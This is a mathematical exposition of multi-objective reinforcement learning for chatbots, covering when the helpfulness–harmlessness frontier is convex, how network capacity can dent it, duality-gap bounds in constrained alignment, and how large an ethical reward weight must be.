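An agent that starts in s₀ makes 1.5 discounted visits to s₀ (one at the start and 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.5 later) and 0.5 discounted visits to s₁. These numbers don't depend on the policy because the actions don't affect the transitions. The value of a deterministic policy is therefore 1.5 times its reward in s₀ plus 0.5 times its reward in s₁.

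| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Value from s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | a₁ | (4, 8.5) |
| a₀ | a₀ | (6.5, 8) |
| a₁ | a₁ | (10, 2.5) |
| a₁ | a₀ | (12.5, 2) |

None of the four policies dominates another. If the agent can use only deterministic policies, the frontier consists of these four points, and (10, 2.5) lies in a dent because the segment from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) passes above it at (10, 4.5). No weighted sum selects (10, 2.5), for the same reason that none selects the compromise chatbot.

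A stochastic policy can reach (10, 4.5). It chooses a₀ in s₁ because both policies at the ends of the segment do. In s₀, it chooses a₀ with probability 5/12 and a₁ with probability 7/12. Its value is 5/12 of (6.5, 8) plus 7/12 of (12.5, 2), which is (10, 4.5). With this policy available, (10, 2.5) is no longer on the frontier.

An optimal policy under constraints needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem has M constraints and some policy satisfies them, there is an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. Here, under the single constraint that the first objective is at least 10, the best value of the second is 4.5, and the policy that achieves (10, 4.5) uses one extra action, in s₀.

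Convexity guarantees that each point on the frontier is optimal for some weights, but the point can still be hard to find by choosing weights. Let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second. The best policy has value (4, 8.5) when w is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) when w is above 1/2. The policy with value (10, 4.5) is optimal only when w is exactly 1/2, where every point on the segment from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) also scores 7.25. Lu and colleagues conclude that stochastic frontier policies are practically impossible to find by choosing weights, since a tiny error in the weight makes a corner of the frontier, here (6.5, 8) or (12.5, 2), optimal instead. When they trained a network on plain weighted sums in this example, its value estimates fluctuated between the corners. To address this, they add a reward term that favours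 randomness and rounds off the frontier.

The example also shows why their main proof has to change the policy in several states at once. The policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both states has value (8.25, 5.25), which is inside the set. Changing its behaviour in only one state always improves one objective and worsens the other. But if the agent always chooses a₀ in s₁ and raises the probability of a₀ in s₀ from 0.5 to 0.6, the value becomes (8.9, 5.6), which is better on both objectives.

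That improvement depends on the starting state. For an agent that starts in s₁, the same change moves the value from (12.75, 3.75) to (16.3, 3.2), so the second objective gets worse. Lu and colleagues show that no small change to this policy improves both objectives from both starting states. A value set and its frontier therefore depend on the distribution of starting states. For a chatbot, this is the distribution of prompts, and a policy on the frontier for one mix of prompts may be dominated for another.

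### Mixtures of whole responses

The theorem requires discounting, but text generation uses a discount factor of 1. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2019) also covers undiscounted processes that eventually stop, with an upper limit on the expected stopping time that holds for every policy. A maximum response length ensures this for a language model. Without a maximum, a policy that never produces the end-of-sequence token would break the condition. For these processes, Feinberg and Piunovskiy report that every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, so the value set of stationary policies is convex.

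Each policy produces a probability distribution over complete histories of states and actions. Any weighted average of two such distributions is also the distribution of some policy. Occupancy measures and value vectors are linear functions of the distribution, so the sets of both are convex. For a language model, a complete history is a prompt and a response. Any distribution over responses defines a token-by-token policy, in which the probability of the next token is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far.

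This makes it possible to write a response-level mixture as a single policy. Suppose a random draw selects policy i with probability αᵢ, and the selected policy writes the entire response. Let pᵢ(h) be the probability that policy i begins its response with the text h. The mixture's probability for the next token a is

π(a | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h), where wᵢ(h) = αᵢ pᵢ(h) / Σⱼ αⱼ pⱼ(h).

The weight wᵢ(h) is the probability that policy i is writing, given the text h so far. It starts at αᵢ, and each new token a multiplies it by πᵢ(a | h)/π(a | h), so it rises when policy i was more likely than the mixture to write that token. Multiplying the mixture's token probabilities along a full response y gives Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y), the probability of y when one policy is drawn with probabilities αᵢ to write the whole response. This is the earlier formula for averaging two policies, with the probability of writing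 h in place of the number of visits.

For instance, suppose a compliant policy starts its responses with "Sure" 80% of the time and a cautious policy does so 10% of the time. An even mixture starts with "Sure" 45% of the time. After that word, the weight on the compliant policy is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. After any other opening, it is 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18. Within a few tokens, one policy usually has nearly all the weight, and the rest of the response should follow that policy.

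Updating the weights after each token affects the mixture's value. In a simple example, responses have two tokens, each A or B. One policy always writes AA, which is worth (1, 0), and another always writes BB, which is worth (0, 1). AB and BA are worth nothing. The even mixture chooses its first token at random. If that token is A, the weight on the AA policy becomes 1 and the second token is also A, and likewise for B. The value is (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the segment. If the weights stayed at one half, the second token would be A or B with equal probability whatever the first was. AA and BB would each appear a quarter of the time, and the value would be only (0.25, 0.25). A policy that could not use the first token when choosing the second could not make this update.

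The unrestricted policy can always do so, since its state includes everything written so far. The ideal value set for text generation is therefore convex, and a dent in a language model's measured frontier must come from the network, its training, the decoding method or measurement error. This assumes that each objective is an average over single responses. If a developer samples two responses and counts only the better one on each objective, the even mixture of AA and BB has value (0.75, 0.75), because three quarters of pairs contain at least one AA and three quarters contain at least one BB. Values are then not linear in the occupancy measure, so the proof does not apply.

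### Greedy decoding and many prompts

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. This removes the randomness that the proof relies on. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note in *Divide and Conquer* that people often prefer deterministic policies because they are safer, easier to interpret or easier to hold to account. They warn that the frontier may then have concave parts. For example, if there is a single prompt and its only possible responses have the values of the three chatbot policies, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), deterministic policies can achieve only those three values, and the frontier is concave around (0.4, 0.4).

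However, a value vector is an average over prompts, and a deterministic policy can respond differently to different prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has the same three possible responses. Answering one fully and refusing the other gives (0.5, 0.5), which dominates compromising on both. With 1,000 such prompts, the policy can answer any number of them fully and refuse the rest. The resulting value vectors are spaced 0.001 apart on each objective along the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so every point on the segment is within about 0.0007 of one of them.

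The Shapley-Folkman theorem generalizes this. Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved it in private correspondence, and the economist Ross Starr first published it in 1969. It implies that any average value a stochastic policy can achieve can also be achieved by one that randomizes on no more prompts than there are objectives. With two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that means at most two prompts, however many there are in total.

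Suppose a policy randomizes between two responses on each of three prompts. Changing the probabilities on one prompt moves the average value along a fixed direction, the difference between the value vectors of its two responses. Three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent, so we can adjust the three prompts' probabilities together without changing the average. We continue until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, so that prompt no longer needs randomness. Repeating this step leaves at most two randomized prompts. On a straight edge of the frontier, all the directions are parallel to the edge, so one randomized prompt is enough.

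Making the last one or two prompts deterministic changes the average only slightly, because each has a small share of it. Starr (2010) gives a bound. If each set in d dimensions fits in a ball of radius L, every point in the convex hull of their sum is within L√d of a point in the sum, no matter how many sets there are. For N equally common prompts, dividing by N turns the sum into an average and the bound into L√d/N. With two objectives scored from 0 to 1, each prompt's set of value vectors fits in a circle of radius √2/2, so the bound is (√2/2) × √2/N = 1/N. With 1,000 prompts, every point in the ideal value set is within 0.001 of the value of some deterministic policy. *An improved bound for the Shapley–Folkman theorem* (Budish and Reny, 2020) tightens the general bound by up to 30%.

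When some prompts are more common than others, the same calculation shows that the distance is at most the share of the most common prompt. If half of all conversations begin with the same prompt, the bound is 0.5, which guarantees very little. Even a small distance can matter if the objectives conflict on few prompts. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on only 10 of 1,000 equally common prompts. The distance is still at most 0.001, but the frontier may cover a range of only 0.01 on each objective, so the distance can be a tenth of that range.

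Feinberg and Piunovskiy study the limiting case in which no single state has a positive probability, either as a starting state or after any action. In that case, deterministic policies can achieve every value vector that stochastic policies can. Text doesn't meet this condition exactly, because each token determines the next state. Feinberg and Piunovskiy credit Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz with an earlier version for one-step problems, which is closer to choosing a whole response as a single action. That version still requires that no single prompt has a positive probability, but a prompt that many users type word for word does.

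Full answers to real prompts differ in how much harm they do, so choosing which prompts to answer is better than tossing a coin. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts. Refusing one has value (0, 1), and fully answering prompt i has value (1, 1 − i/1000), so the harm rises from 0.001 to 1. Tossing a coin for each prompt gives about (0.5, 0.75), while answering the 500 least harmful prompts and refusing the rest gives about (0.5, 0.875).

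Maximizing a weighted sum easily finds such policies. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, a full answer to prompt i scores higher than a refusal when w/(1 − w) is greater than i/1000. Raising w switches the prompts from refusal to full answers one at a time, and at a weight just above 1/3 the policy fully answers the first 500. The frontier has 1,001 corners, each selected by its own range of weights. Neighbouring corners differ by only 0.001 in helpfulness, so it hardly matters that weights rarely select a point between them.

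But having so many prompts can also make the required ethical weight large. If harmlessness is the ethical reward, the only fully ethical policy in this example refuses everything. Answering the least harmful prompt adds 0.001 to average helpfulness and subtracts 0.000001 from average harmlessness, so the ethical weight must exceed 1,000 for refusing that prompt to score higher. With more prompts whose harms are closer to zero, the required weight grows without limit, as it does for the quarter circle.

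The Shapley-Folkman argument shows that good deterministic policies exist, but greedy decoding of a stochastic model may not produce one. Suppose a model gives the full answer with probability 0.51 and the refusal with probability 0.49 on every prompt, and the two responses begin with different tokens. Sampling from it has value (0.51, 0.49) on the earlier set of identical prompts. Greedy decoding always picks the first token of the full answer, so its value is (1, 0). Adding more prompts doesn't help, because greedy decoding gives the full answer on all of them.

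Deterministic policies fill the dent only if they can choose separately on each prompt. If a network could express only the three chatbot policies, greedy decoding would leave the same dent with a million prompts as with one.

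## How limited capacity can bend the frontier inward

The convexity proof derives a third policy by averaging the occupancy measures of two others. A table can store any policy this produces, but a network can represent the policy only if some setting of its parameters produces it, and the proof does not provide one. Averaging the parameters of the two original policies generally won't produce it, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters.

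Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, train neural policies for simulated robots on weighted sums. They justify this with a theorem by Lu and colleagues that covers all stationary policies, but they apply it only to the policies their network can express. Those policies draw each action from a normal distribution, which has only one peak. They can't represent an even mixture of a policy that steers left and one that steers right, because that mixture has two peaks. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the case where one network can express the whole frontier from the "misspecified" case where it can't. They call the second case more involved and leave its theory to others.

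A missing mixture causes a dent only if the network also can't express any other policy with the same value vector or a better one.

### A model that cannot see its first token

A very small model is enough to produce a dent. Take the earlier two-token task, where AA is worth (1, 0), BB is worth (0, 1) and the other responses nothing. Suppose the model cannot use the first token when it chooses the second. It then has only two parameters, the probability p that the first token is A and the probability q that the second is A. Its value vector is

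(x, y) = (pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

To find the frontier, fix x = pq. Multiplying out the second value gives y = 1 − (p + q) + x, which is largest when p + q is smallest. Among pairs with a given product, the sum is smallest when the two numbers are equal, so p = q = √x. The highest possible y is therefore 1 − 2√x + x = (1 − √x)², and the frontier is the curve

√x + √y = 1.

The curve sags below the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

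| p = q | Value vector | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | (0.0625, 0.5625) | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | (0.5625, 0.0625) | 0.3125 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

At weights w and 1 − w, the score is wpq + (1 − w)(1 − p)(1 − q). For a fixed q this is linear in p, so some best choice of p is 0 or 1, and the same goes for q. Always writing AA scores w, always writing BB scores 1 − w, and the other two combinations score 0. The maximum is therefore the larger of w and 1 − w, which is reached at an endpoint of the frontier. No frontier point between the endpoints reaches it. At these points p = q and p is strictly between 0 and 1, so p² is less than p and (1 − p)² is less than 1 − p. The score wp² + (1 − w)(1 − p)² is then below wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), a weighted average of the two endpoint scores that cannot exceed the larger one.

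A weighted sum thus misses the entire frontier except for its two ends, even with a perfect optimizer. The frontier's midpoint is (0.25, 0.25), while an unrestricted policy achieves (0.5, 0.5). Longer responses bend the frontier further inward. If only T A's in a row or T B's in a row get any reward, the frontier is x^(1/T) + y^(1/T) = 1, and its midpoint is 1/2^T on each objective. With ten tokens, that is less than 0.001.

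Letting the model remember its first token removes most of the inward bend. Suppose the model adds a fixed bonus to the log-odds of repeating that token, large enough that a model with no other preference repeats it 99% of the time. The best even compromise is then (0.495, 0.495), only 0.005 below the segment on each objective. A weighted sum still misses this compromise, because the weighted score is convex in p and so is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, but missing it matters little.

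Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't have this limit because they read all the earlier tokens when they choose the next one. A generator that drew several tokens at once, each independently, would have it. If limited capacity bends the frontier of a real chatbot inward, it has to do so in another way.

### Shared parameters, output layers and adapters

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves its response to one prompt may alter its responses to others. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts whose harm rises evenly from 0.001 to 1, answering the 500 least harmful and refusing the rest gave about (0.5, 0.875).

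Now suppose the model's only adjustable parameter is a threshold for how innocent a prompt must look before the model answers it, and that more harmful prompts look more innocent. As the threshold falls, the model answers the most harmful prompts first. When it answers a fraction t of them, its harmlessness is about 1 − t + t²/2. At t = 0.5 the value is (0.5, 0.625), which is below the segment between refusing everything and answering everything, since that segment passes through (0.5, 0.75). The intermediate thresholds all fall below this segment, so a weighted sum selects only the two extremes.

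With one more parameter that let training turn off its sensitivity to appearances, the model could answer every prompt with the same probability and reach the segment. Large networks have far more freedom than that, so the example shows how the problem can arise but is not evidence that chatbots have it.

Researchers have directly studied the limit imposed by the output layer. A language model summarizes the text so far in a context vector with d components, and it stores a vector of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, arrange the logits in a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. Because every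 entry is a dot product of d-component vectors, the matrix has rank at most d, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of at most d rows. They prove that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the model gives the wrong probabilities in at least one context, however powerful the rest of the network is.

Their remedy was to compute several softmax distributions and average the probabilities. The logarithm of such an average is not a linear function of the context vectors, so the limit on the rank disappears. Averaging the context vectors before the softmax leaves the limit in place, because it only produces another context vector. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus, the averaged model lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. An average of two softmax distributions may lie outside what a single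 softmax layer can express, which matters for the shape of the frontier.

A case with d = 1 shows how this can create a dent. Let three tokens A, B and C have the fixed vectors 1, 0 and −1, so a context vector h gives them logits h, 0 and −h. Let A be worth (1, 0), C be worth (0, 1) and B be worth (0, 0). A large positive h makes A almost certain, and a large negative h does the same for C. No h makes A and C both likely and B unlikely, because B's logit is always midway between the other two. B's probability is √(xy), where x and y are the probabilities of A and C, so the achievable values satisfy x + y + √(xy) = 1. The even compromise is therefore (1/3, 1/3) instead of (1/2, 1/2), and a weighted sum again drives the model to one end. A second dimension in which B's vector differs from the others would let the model suppress B and remove the dent.

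Yang and colleagues worked with recurrent networks whose context vectors typically had a few hundred components. Current models have thousands, but the limit on the rank remains because that is still fewer than the tokens in their vocabularies. The limit plausibly matters less for a mixture of a compliant policy and a cautious one, because the two differ mainly in how they open a response, and shifting probability between a few openings requires few dimensions. The opposite worry is also only plausible. A lower perplexity shows that the bottleneck affected how well small models predicted text, but it does not measure the effect on a frontier of rewards.

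Terekhov and Gulcehre made a related observation when they tried to train one network to produce a different policy for each set of objective weights. In preliminary experiments, they gave each objective its own output and interpolated between the logits, but found this was not expressive enough. Interpolating in an earlier, higher-dimensional layer worked better. Their experiments used small control problems, and interpolating logits is not the same as mixing policies, but the result shows that where a network combines behaviours can limit the available trade-offs.

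The argument that low-rank adapters bend the frontier inward rests only on analogy. An adapter leaves the original weight matrices frozen and adds to each a trainable matrix of some small rank r. The average of two matrices of rank r can have rank 2r, so an adapter of rank r may be unable to express the halfway point between two fine-tuned models. But averaging the models' parameters wouldn't produce the mixture of their policies. An adapter of the same rank might express that mixture, or an equally good policy, with quite different parameters.

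### Small networks with several tasks

The strongest theoretical result on capacity and weighted sums comes from multi-task learning, where one network makes predictions for several tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear network with one hidden layer of q units that all tasks share. Each of the k tasks has its own output and a squared-error loss. If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for the hidden units.

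With one hidden unit, the network keeps a single direction in the space spanned by the tasks' ideal predictions. The closer a task's ideal prediction lies to that direction or its opposite, the better the network does on that task, since the task's own output can reverse the sign. With k tasks, these reversals make the set of achievable results a union of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Where two surfaces meet on the frontier, they usually form a crease that points inward. A weighted sum can select a smooth point of the boundary only if the weights match the slope there. The two surfaces have different slopes at a crease, so no single set of weights matches both.

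Hu and colleagues give conditions under which weighted sums reach the whole frontier. For q = 1, it must be possible to reverse the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. For q = k − 1, it must be possible to reverse signs so that the inverse of the matrix of their inner products has no negative entries. These conditions are always sufficient. The proof that they are also necessary assumes that the frontier is connected and that the crease isn't at its edge, but neither assumption is needed for three tasks. If the ideal predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that the condition for q = 1 holds falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

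A small example, worked out from their formulas, shows how the result depends on width. Take three tasks whose ideal predictions have length 1 and a correlation of 2/3 with each other. A network with two hidden units has to discard one direction, and each task's loss is the square of its component in that direction. Discarding the difference between tasks 1 and 2 gives each of them a loss of 1/6 and task 3 a loss of zero. The other two pairs give similar networks. Choosing among these three networks at random gives each task an average loss of 1/9, or 0.111. The best single network with equal losses on all three tasks has a loss of 7/57, or 0.123, on each. That network is on the frontier, but for any weights, at least one of the other three has a lower weighted loss.

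With one hidden unit, the same tasks satisfy the condition for q = 1 because their correlations are all positive, so weighted sums can reach the whole frontier. With three hidden units, the network can make all three ideal predictions at once, so the frontier is a single point and there is no trade-off. Adding capacity therefore creates the dent at two hidden units and removes it at three.

Hu and colleagues also tested a network with one hidden unit on three tasks from SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot arm. They trained it with 100,000 random sets of weights. The solutions clustered near the corners of the frontier and along parts of its edges, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. Two algorithms that adjust the balance between tasks during training found solutions in the middle. The network's value set therefore includes solutions that weighted sums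 missed. A better optimizer would not remove this limit on weighted sums, because the theorem holds for any optimizer.

The theorem has limited implications for chatbots. With only two tasks, reversing one sign always satisfies the condition, so the linear model's frontier never has an inward dent that weighted sums would miss. Helpfulness and harmlessness are two objectives, so the theorem becomes relevant only with a third, such as honesty. It also covers only linear networks, and the analysis leaves out widths between 1 and k − 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier experiments on modern networks, well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat the specialized algorithms, and they say no theory yet explains this.

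The other half of their result, that a wide enough network reduces the frontier to a point, depends on the tasks having separate outputs. A single network can then give the correct answers for every task, so the tasks conflict only over hidden units, and enough hidden units remove the conflict. A chatbot gives one response, which both reward models score. If a user asks for something dangerous, the full answer is both helpful and harmful, and no amount of capacity produces a response that is both the full answer and a refusal. In the AA/BB task, even an unrestricted policy faces the frontier x + y = 1. More capacity straightens the memoryless model's curved frontier into that segment but does not reduce it to a point.

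Hu and colleagues also propose a remedy for narrow networks: pick one of two trained networks at random for each prediction. This fills in the dents in the frontier, as a response-level mixture does. They describe randomization as a way to increase the original network's representation power. A single network without this randomization may not be able to imitate it.

### How close to convex a flexible network has to be

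A network can have nearly the same value as a mixture without expressing it exactly. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that a single setting of the network's parameters can bring its next-token distribution within total variation distance e of the desired one after every prefix.

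Suppose the desired policy and the network each write a response, with their random draws linked so that their tokens differ as rarely as possible. While the two texts match, the chance that the next token differs is at most e. Over T tokens, the chance that the texts differ at all is at most 1 − (1 − e)^T, which is no more than Te. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected rewards differ by at most the same amount.

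If the desired policy is a response-level mixture of two policies that the network can express, its value vector lies on the segment between theirs. The network can express a policy whose value on each objective is within Te of the mixture's, so no dent in the frontier can be deeper than Te.

For a response of 500 tokens, an error of e = 0.0001 per token gives a bound of 0.05. The frontier may have a slight dent, but a developer would lose little on a scale from 0 to 1. An error ten times larger, e = 0.001, gives a bound of 0.5, or 0.39 with the exact formula. That allows a dent deeper than the 0.25 dent in the memoryless model, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

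The bound assumes the worst error at every token, but mixtures are probably easier to approximate than that. The probability of parting is at most the sum of the errors at each position, averaged over texts sampled from the desired policy. As the mixture formula shows, the first few tokens usually reveal which of the two policies generated the text. After that, the network only has to match that one policy, which it can express. If the error is 0.001 for the first 20 tokens and negligible afterwards, the bound is 0.02 instead of 0.5. But the network still has to hold both policies in one set of parameters and switch between them based on the opening, which a network with barely enough capacity for either policy might fail to do.

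The actual loss can also be smaller than the bound. In the two-token example with the 99% chance of repetition, the second token's distribution is 0.01 away from that of the even mixture. The bound on the dent's depth is therefore 0.01, but the true depth is 0.005.

Comparing network sizes gives another argument for near-convexity. A network with a little over twice the parameters of a smaller one can contain two versions of it, with different weights, and combine their probabilities by the mixture formula. This requires an output layer that averages probabilities, like that of Yang and colleagues. The larger network can then achieve every point on the segment between any two value vectors the smaller one can achieve. If every value vector the larger network can achieve is within 0.02 on each objective of one the smaller network can achieve, the smaller network's dents are at most 0.02 deep.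 Deep dents are thus most likely where extra capacity would still improve the rewards considerably.

### Bounds on the duality gap

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning bound the depth of dents in the frontier, which they call the duality gap. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose harmlessness is at least c. The Lagrangian method drops the constraint and maximizes helpfulness + λ(harmlessness − c) for a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The added term is zero or more for any policy that meets the constraint, so this maximum is never below the best helpfulness under the constraint. The dual value is the smallest such maximum over all λ, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best helpfulness under the constraint.

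For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, so its maximum depends only on the convex hull of the value set. The duality gap is therefore the difference in helpfulness between the hull's frontier and the actual frontier at harmlessness c. In the memoryless AA/BB model with c = 0.25, the best achievable helpfulness is (1 − √0.25)² = 0.25. The Lagrangian's maximum is max(1, λ) − 0.25λ, which is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.75, so the duality gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

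Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero over all stochastic policies if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the convexity of occupancy measures. They then consider policies with parameters, and call a parameterization ε-universal if for every policy there is a parameter setting whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in every state. The difference is the sum of the absolute differences over all actions, which is twice the total variation distance. Under these assumptions, the dual value for the parameterized policies, D_θ, satisfies

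P* ≥ D_θ ≥ P* − (B₀ + B‖λ‖₁) ε/(1 − γ).

P* is the constrained optimum over all policies, B₀ and B are bounds on the rewards, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers when the constraints are slightly tighter. The loss grows with the error ε, the horizon 1/(1 − γ), and how much tightening the constraints lowers the optimum.

The formula follows from a lemma about occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1, and it is correct for values scaled the same way. But the paper defines value as total discounted reward, for which the argument gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). For example, let γ be 0.99 and suppose the ideal policy earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. A policy with a 0.5% chance at each step of entering a state with no further reward differs from the ideal one by ε = 0.01. The printed formula allows a loss of 1, but this policy loses about 33.

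Paternain and colleagues also tested the effect of capacity in a grid world. An agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and the constraint was to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They limited the policy by merging neighbouring states, so that it had to act the same way throughout each group. The memoryless model has the same kind of limit, since it cannot distinguish a text that begins with A from one that begins with B. The duality gap grew as the groups got larger, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. Part of the measured gap may come from training rather than from limited capacity.

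For language models, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, state a bound on the gap within the parameterized family itself. They train models to translate questions into database queries, with correctness as the reward and constraints on matters such as format. They treat the whole response as one action, which removes the discount factor, and include a KL penalty with coefficient β. Their bound is

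0 ≤ duality gap ≤ (β + B + B‖λ‖₁)ν,

where ν, the parameterization gap, plays the role of ε for whole responses. If ν is zero, so is the duality gap.

The theorem has three assumptions. The reward and the constraint scores, measured from their thresholds, must lie between −B and B. For any policy, some parameter setting must match its response distribution and its KL penalty to within ν. Some setting must also satisfy every constraint with a margin greater than Bν. As printed, the second assumption allows a different parameter setting for each prompt, but the bound requires one setting that works for all prompts. Otherwise, the assumption would ignore the effect of sharing parameters.

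If a whole response is treated as one action, ν can grow with the response's length because errors accumulate across tokens. If each next-token distribution is within total variation 0.0001 of its target, a 500-token response can differ by almost 0.1 in the measure that defines ν. With β = 0.1, B = 1 and one multiplier equal to 1, the bound on the duality gap is then about 0.2, provided that the KL penalties also match. With an error of 0.001 per token, the bound is about 1.65, which exceeds the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1.

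The required margin is even harder to meet. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, each constraint requires responses to have some property at least 95% of the time. No policy can exceed that threshold by more than 0.05, so the theorem applies only if ν is below 0.05. For 500-token responses, this means an error of about 0.00005 per token. The experiments measure the accuracy of the queries and how well the constraints are met, but not ν.

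Taken literally, the assumption that the network can approximate *every* policy is false for any language model. Roughly 10⁴⁵ ten-token texts can follow a prompt, and a deterministic policy can choose any of 32,000 tokens after each one. Specifying such a policy takes about 15 bits per text, or more than 10⁴⁶ bits in all, while a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has only about 10¹³ bits. To come within total variation 0.5 of every such policy, the network would need a different parameter setting for each, and it has far too few settings. The worst-case error is therefore at least 0.5 per token, which makes the bounds useless.

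Paternain and colleagues say that a larger parameterization can make the error arbitrarily small. This is true as the number of parameters grows without limit, but it doesn't help with a network of fixed size. They also warn that most parameterizations in the literature are not universal, since the network often outputs only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies their definition to objectives that account for risk and obtains a loss of the same order, ε/(1 − γ).

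Other work on constrained alignment proves a zero duality gap only for unrestricted policies. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) optimize over response distributions directly, where the KL-penalized problem is concave and has an explicit solution for each multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the problem is no longer concave in the parameters when policies come from a parameterized family. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) leaves parameterized policies to future work for a similar reason.

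A problem can be non-concave in the parameters and still have a convex value set. For example, a softmax table's values are not concave in its logits, but the table can approximate any stochastic policy arbitrarily closely. Non-concavity makes training harder, but dents in the frontier come only from policies the network cannot express or approximate. Knowing how well a network approximates mixtures of its own good policies, on the texts those mixtures produce, would be enough to bound the dents. This approximation error could be far smaller than the worst case over all policies, but none of these papers estimates it for a language model.

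## Whether a finite ethical weight still works for a restricted or KL-penalized model

The threshold result of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues requires a network to express only one policy, the ethical-optimal one, whereas a convex frontier requires it to approximate mixtures of many policies. If the network can express the ethical-optimal policy, the ethical weight that works for an unrestricted model still works. If it can only approximate that policy, the weight must exceed the exact threshold by some margin, and a KL penalty increases that margin.

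### When the old weight carries over

Suppose the ethical weight w is larger than w*, the exact threshold over all policies. Then every policy that maximizes V₀ + wE is ethical-optimal. If a network can express only some policies, but at least one of them is ethical-optimal, that policy still has the highest score, and any policy that ties with it is also ethical-optimal. The weight therefore works for this network whatever the shape of its value set, though a smaller weight may be enough. In the Public Civility Game, a network that could express the Ethical and Unethical policies but not the Regimented one would need a weight of only about 5.5 instead of 7.

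A softmax model usually fails the condition. The exponential of a finite logit is positive, so the model gives every token some probability in every context. It therefore gives some probability to every text that breaks a norm, whereas an ethical policy must never break one. Suppose a harmful response is worth (1, −1) in individual and ethical value, and a safe one is worth (0, 0). The threshold weight is 1. At a weight of 2, a model that gives the harmful response with probability p scores −p, so training can keep lowering p without reaching a best policy. Greedy decoding and sampling only from the few most probable tokens avoid this problem because they give all other tokens a probability of exactly zero.

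A model that can bring p as close to zero as it likes loses almost nothing. Limited capacity can do more damage. In another invented example, responses have two tokens, each A or B. AA is worth (0, 0), AB and BA are worth (1, 0), and BB is worth (2, −1). An unrestricted policy can always write AB, which is ethical-optimal, and any weight above 1 is enough because BB has only 1 more individual value than AB and 1 less ethical value. But suppose the model must choose each token independently, with the same probability p of writing B. Its value vector is (2p, −p²), and its score 2p − wp² is highest at p = 1/w for any weight w of 1 or more. A weight of 2 gives (1, −0.25), and a weight of 10 gives (0.2, −0.01). No finite weight removes the harm completely, and raising the weight to reduce it also reduces the individual value.

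This model can express an ethical policy, since it always writes AA when p = 0, but it can't express the ethical-optimal policy of the unrestricted problem. Its frontier bulges outward, so a weighted sum can reach every point except the harmless end. Limited capacity has made the finite threshold on the ethical weight infinite, even though the frontier has no dent.

### How far an approximate model can fall short

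If the network can nearly express the ethical-optimal policy, a weight above the threshold still limits the harm. Three quantities determine by how much:

- The network can express some policy whose individual and ethical values are each at most e below the ethical-optimal values V₀* and E*.
- Training returns a policy π whose weighted sum is at most d below the best the network can reach.
- The weight w is larger than the exact threshold w*.

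The nearby policy scores at least V₀* + wE* − (1 + w)e, because it loses at most e on the individual objective and we on the weighted ethical one. The trained policy therefore satisfies

V₀(π) + wE(π) ≥ V₀* + wE* − (1 + w)e − d.

By the definition of w*, no policy gains more than w* units of individual value per unit of ethical value it gives up, so

V₀(π) ≤ V₀* + w*(E* − E(π)).

Substituting this into the first inequality and rearranging gives

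E* − E(π) ≤ ((1 + w)e + d) / (w − w*).

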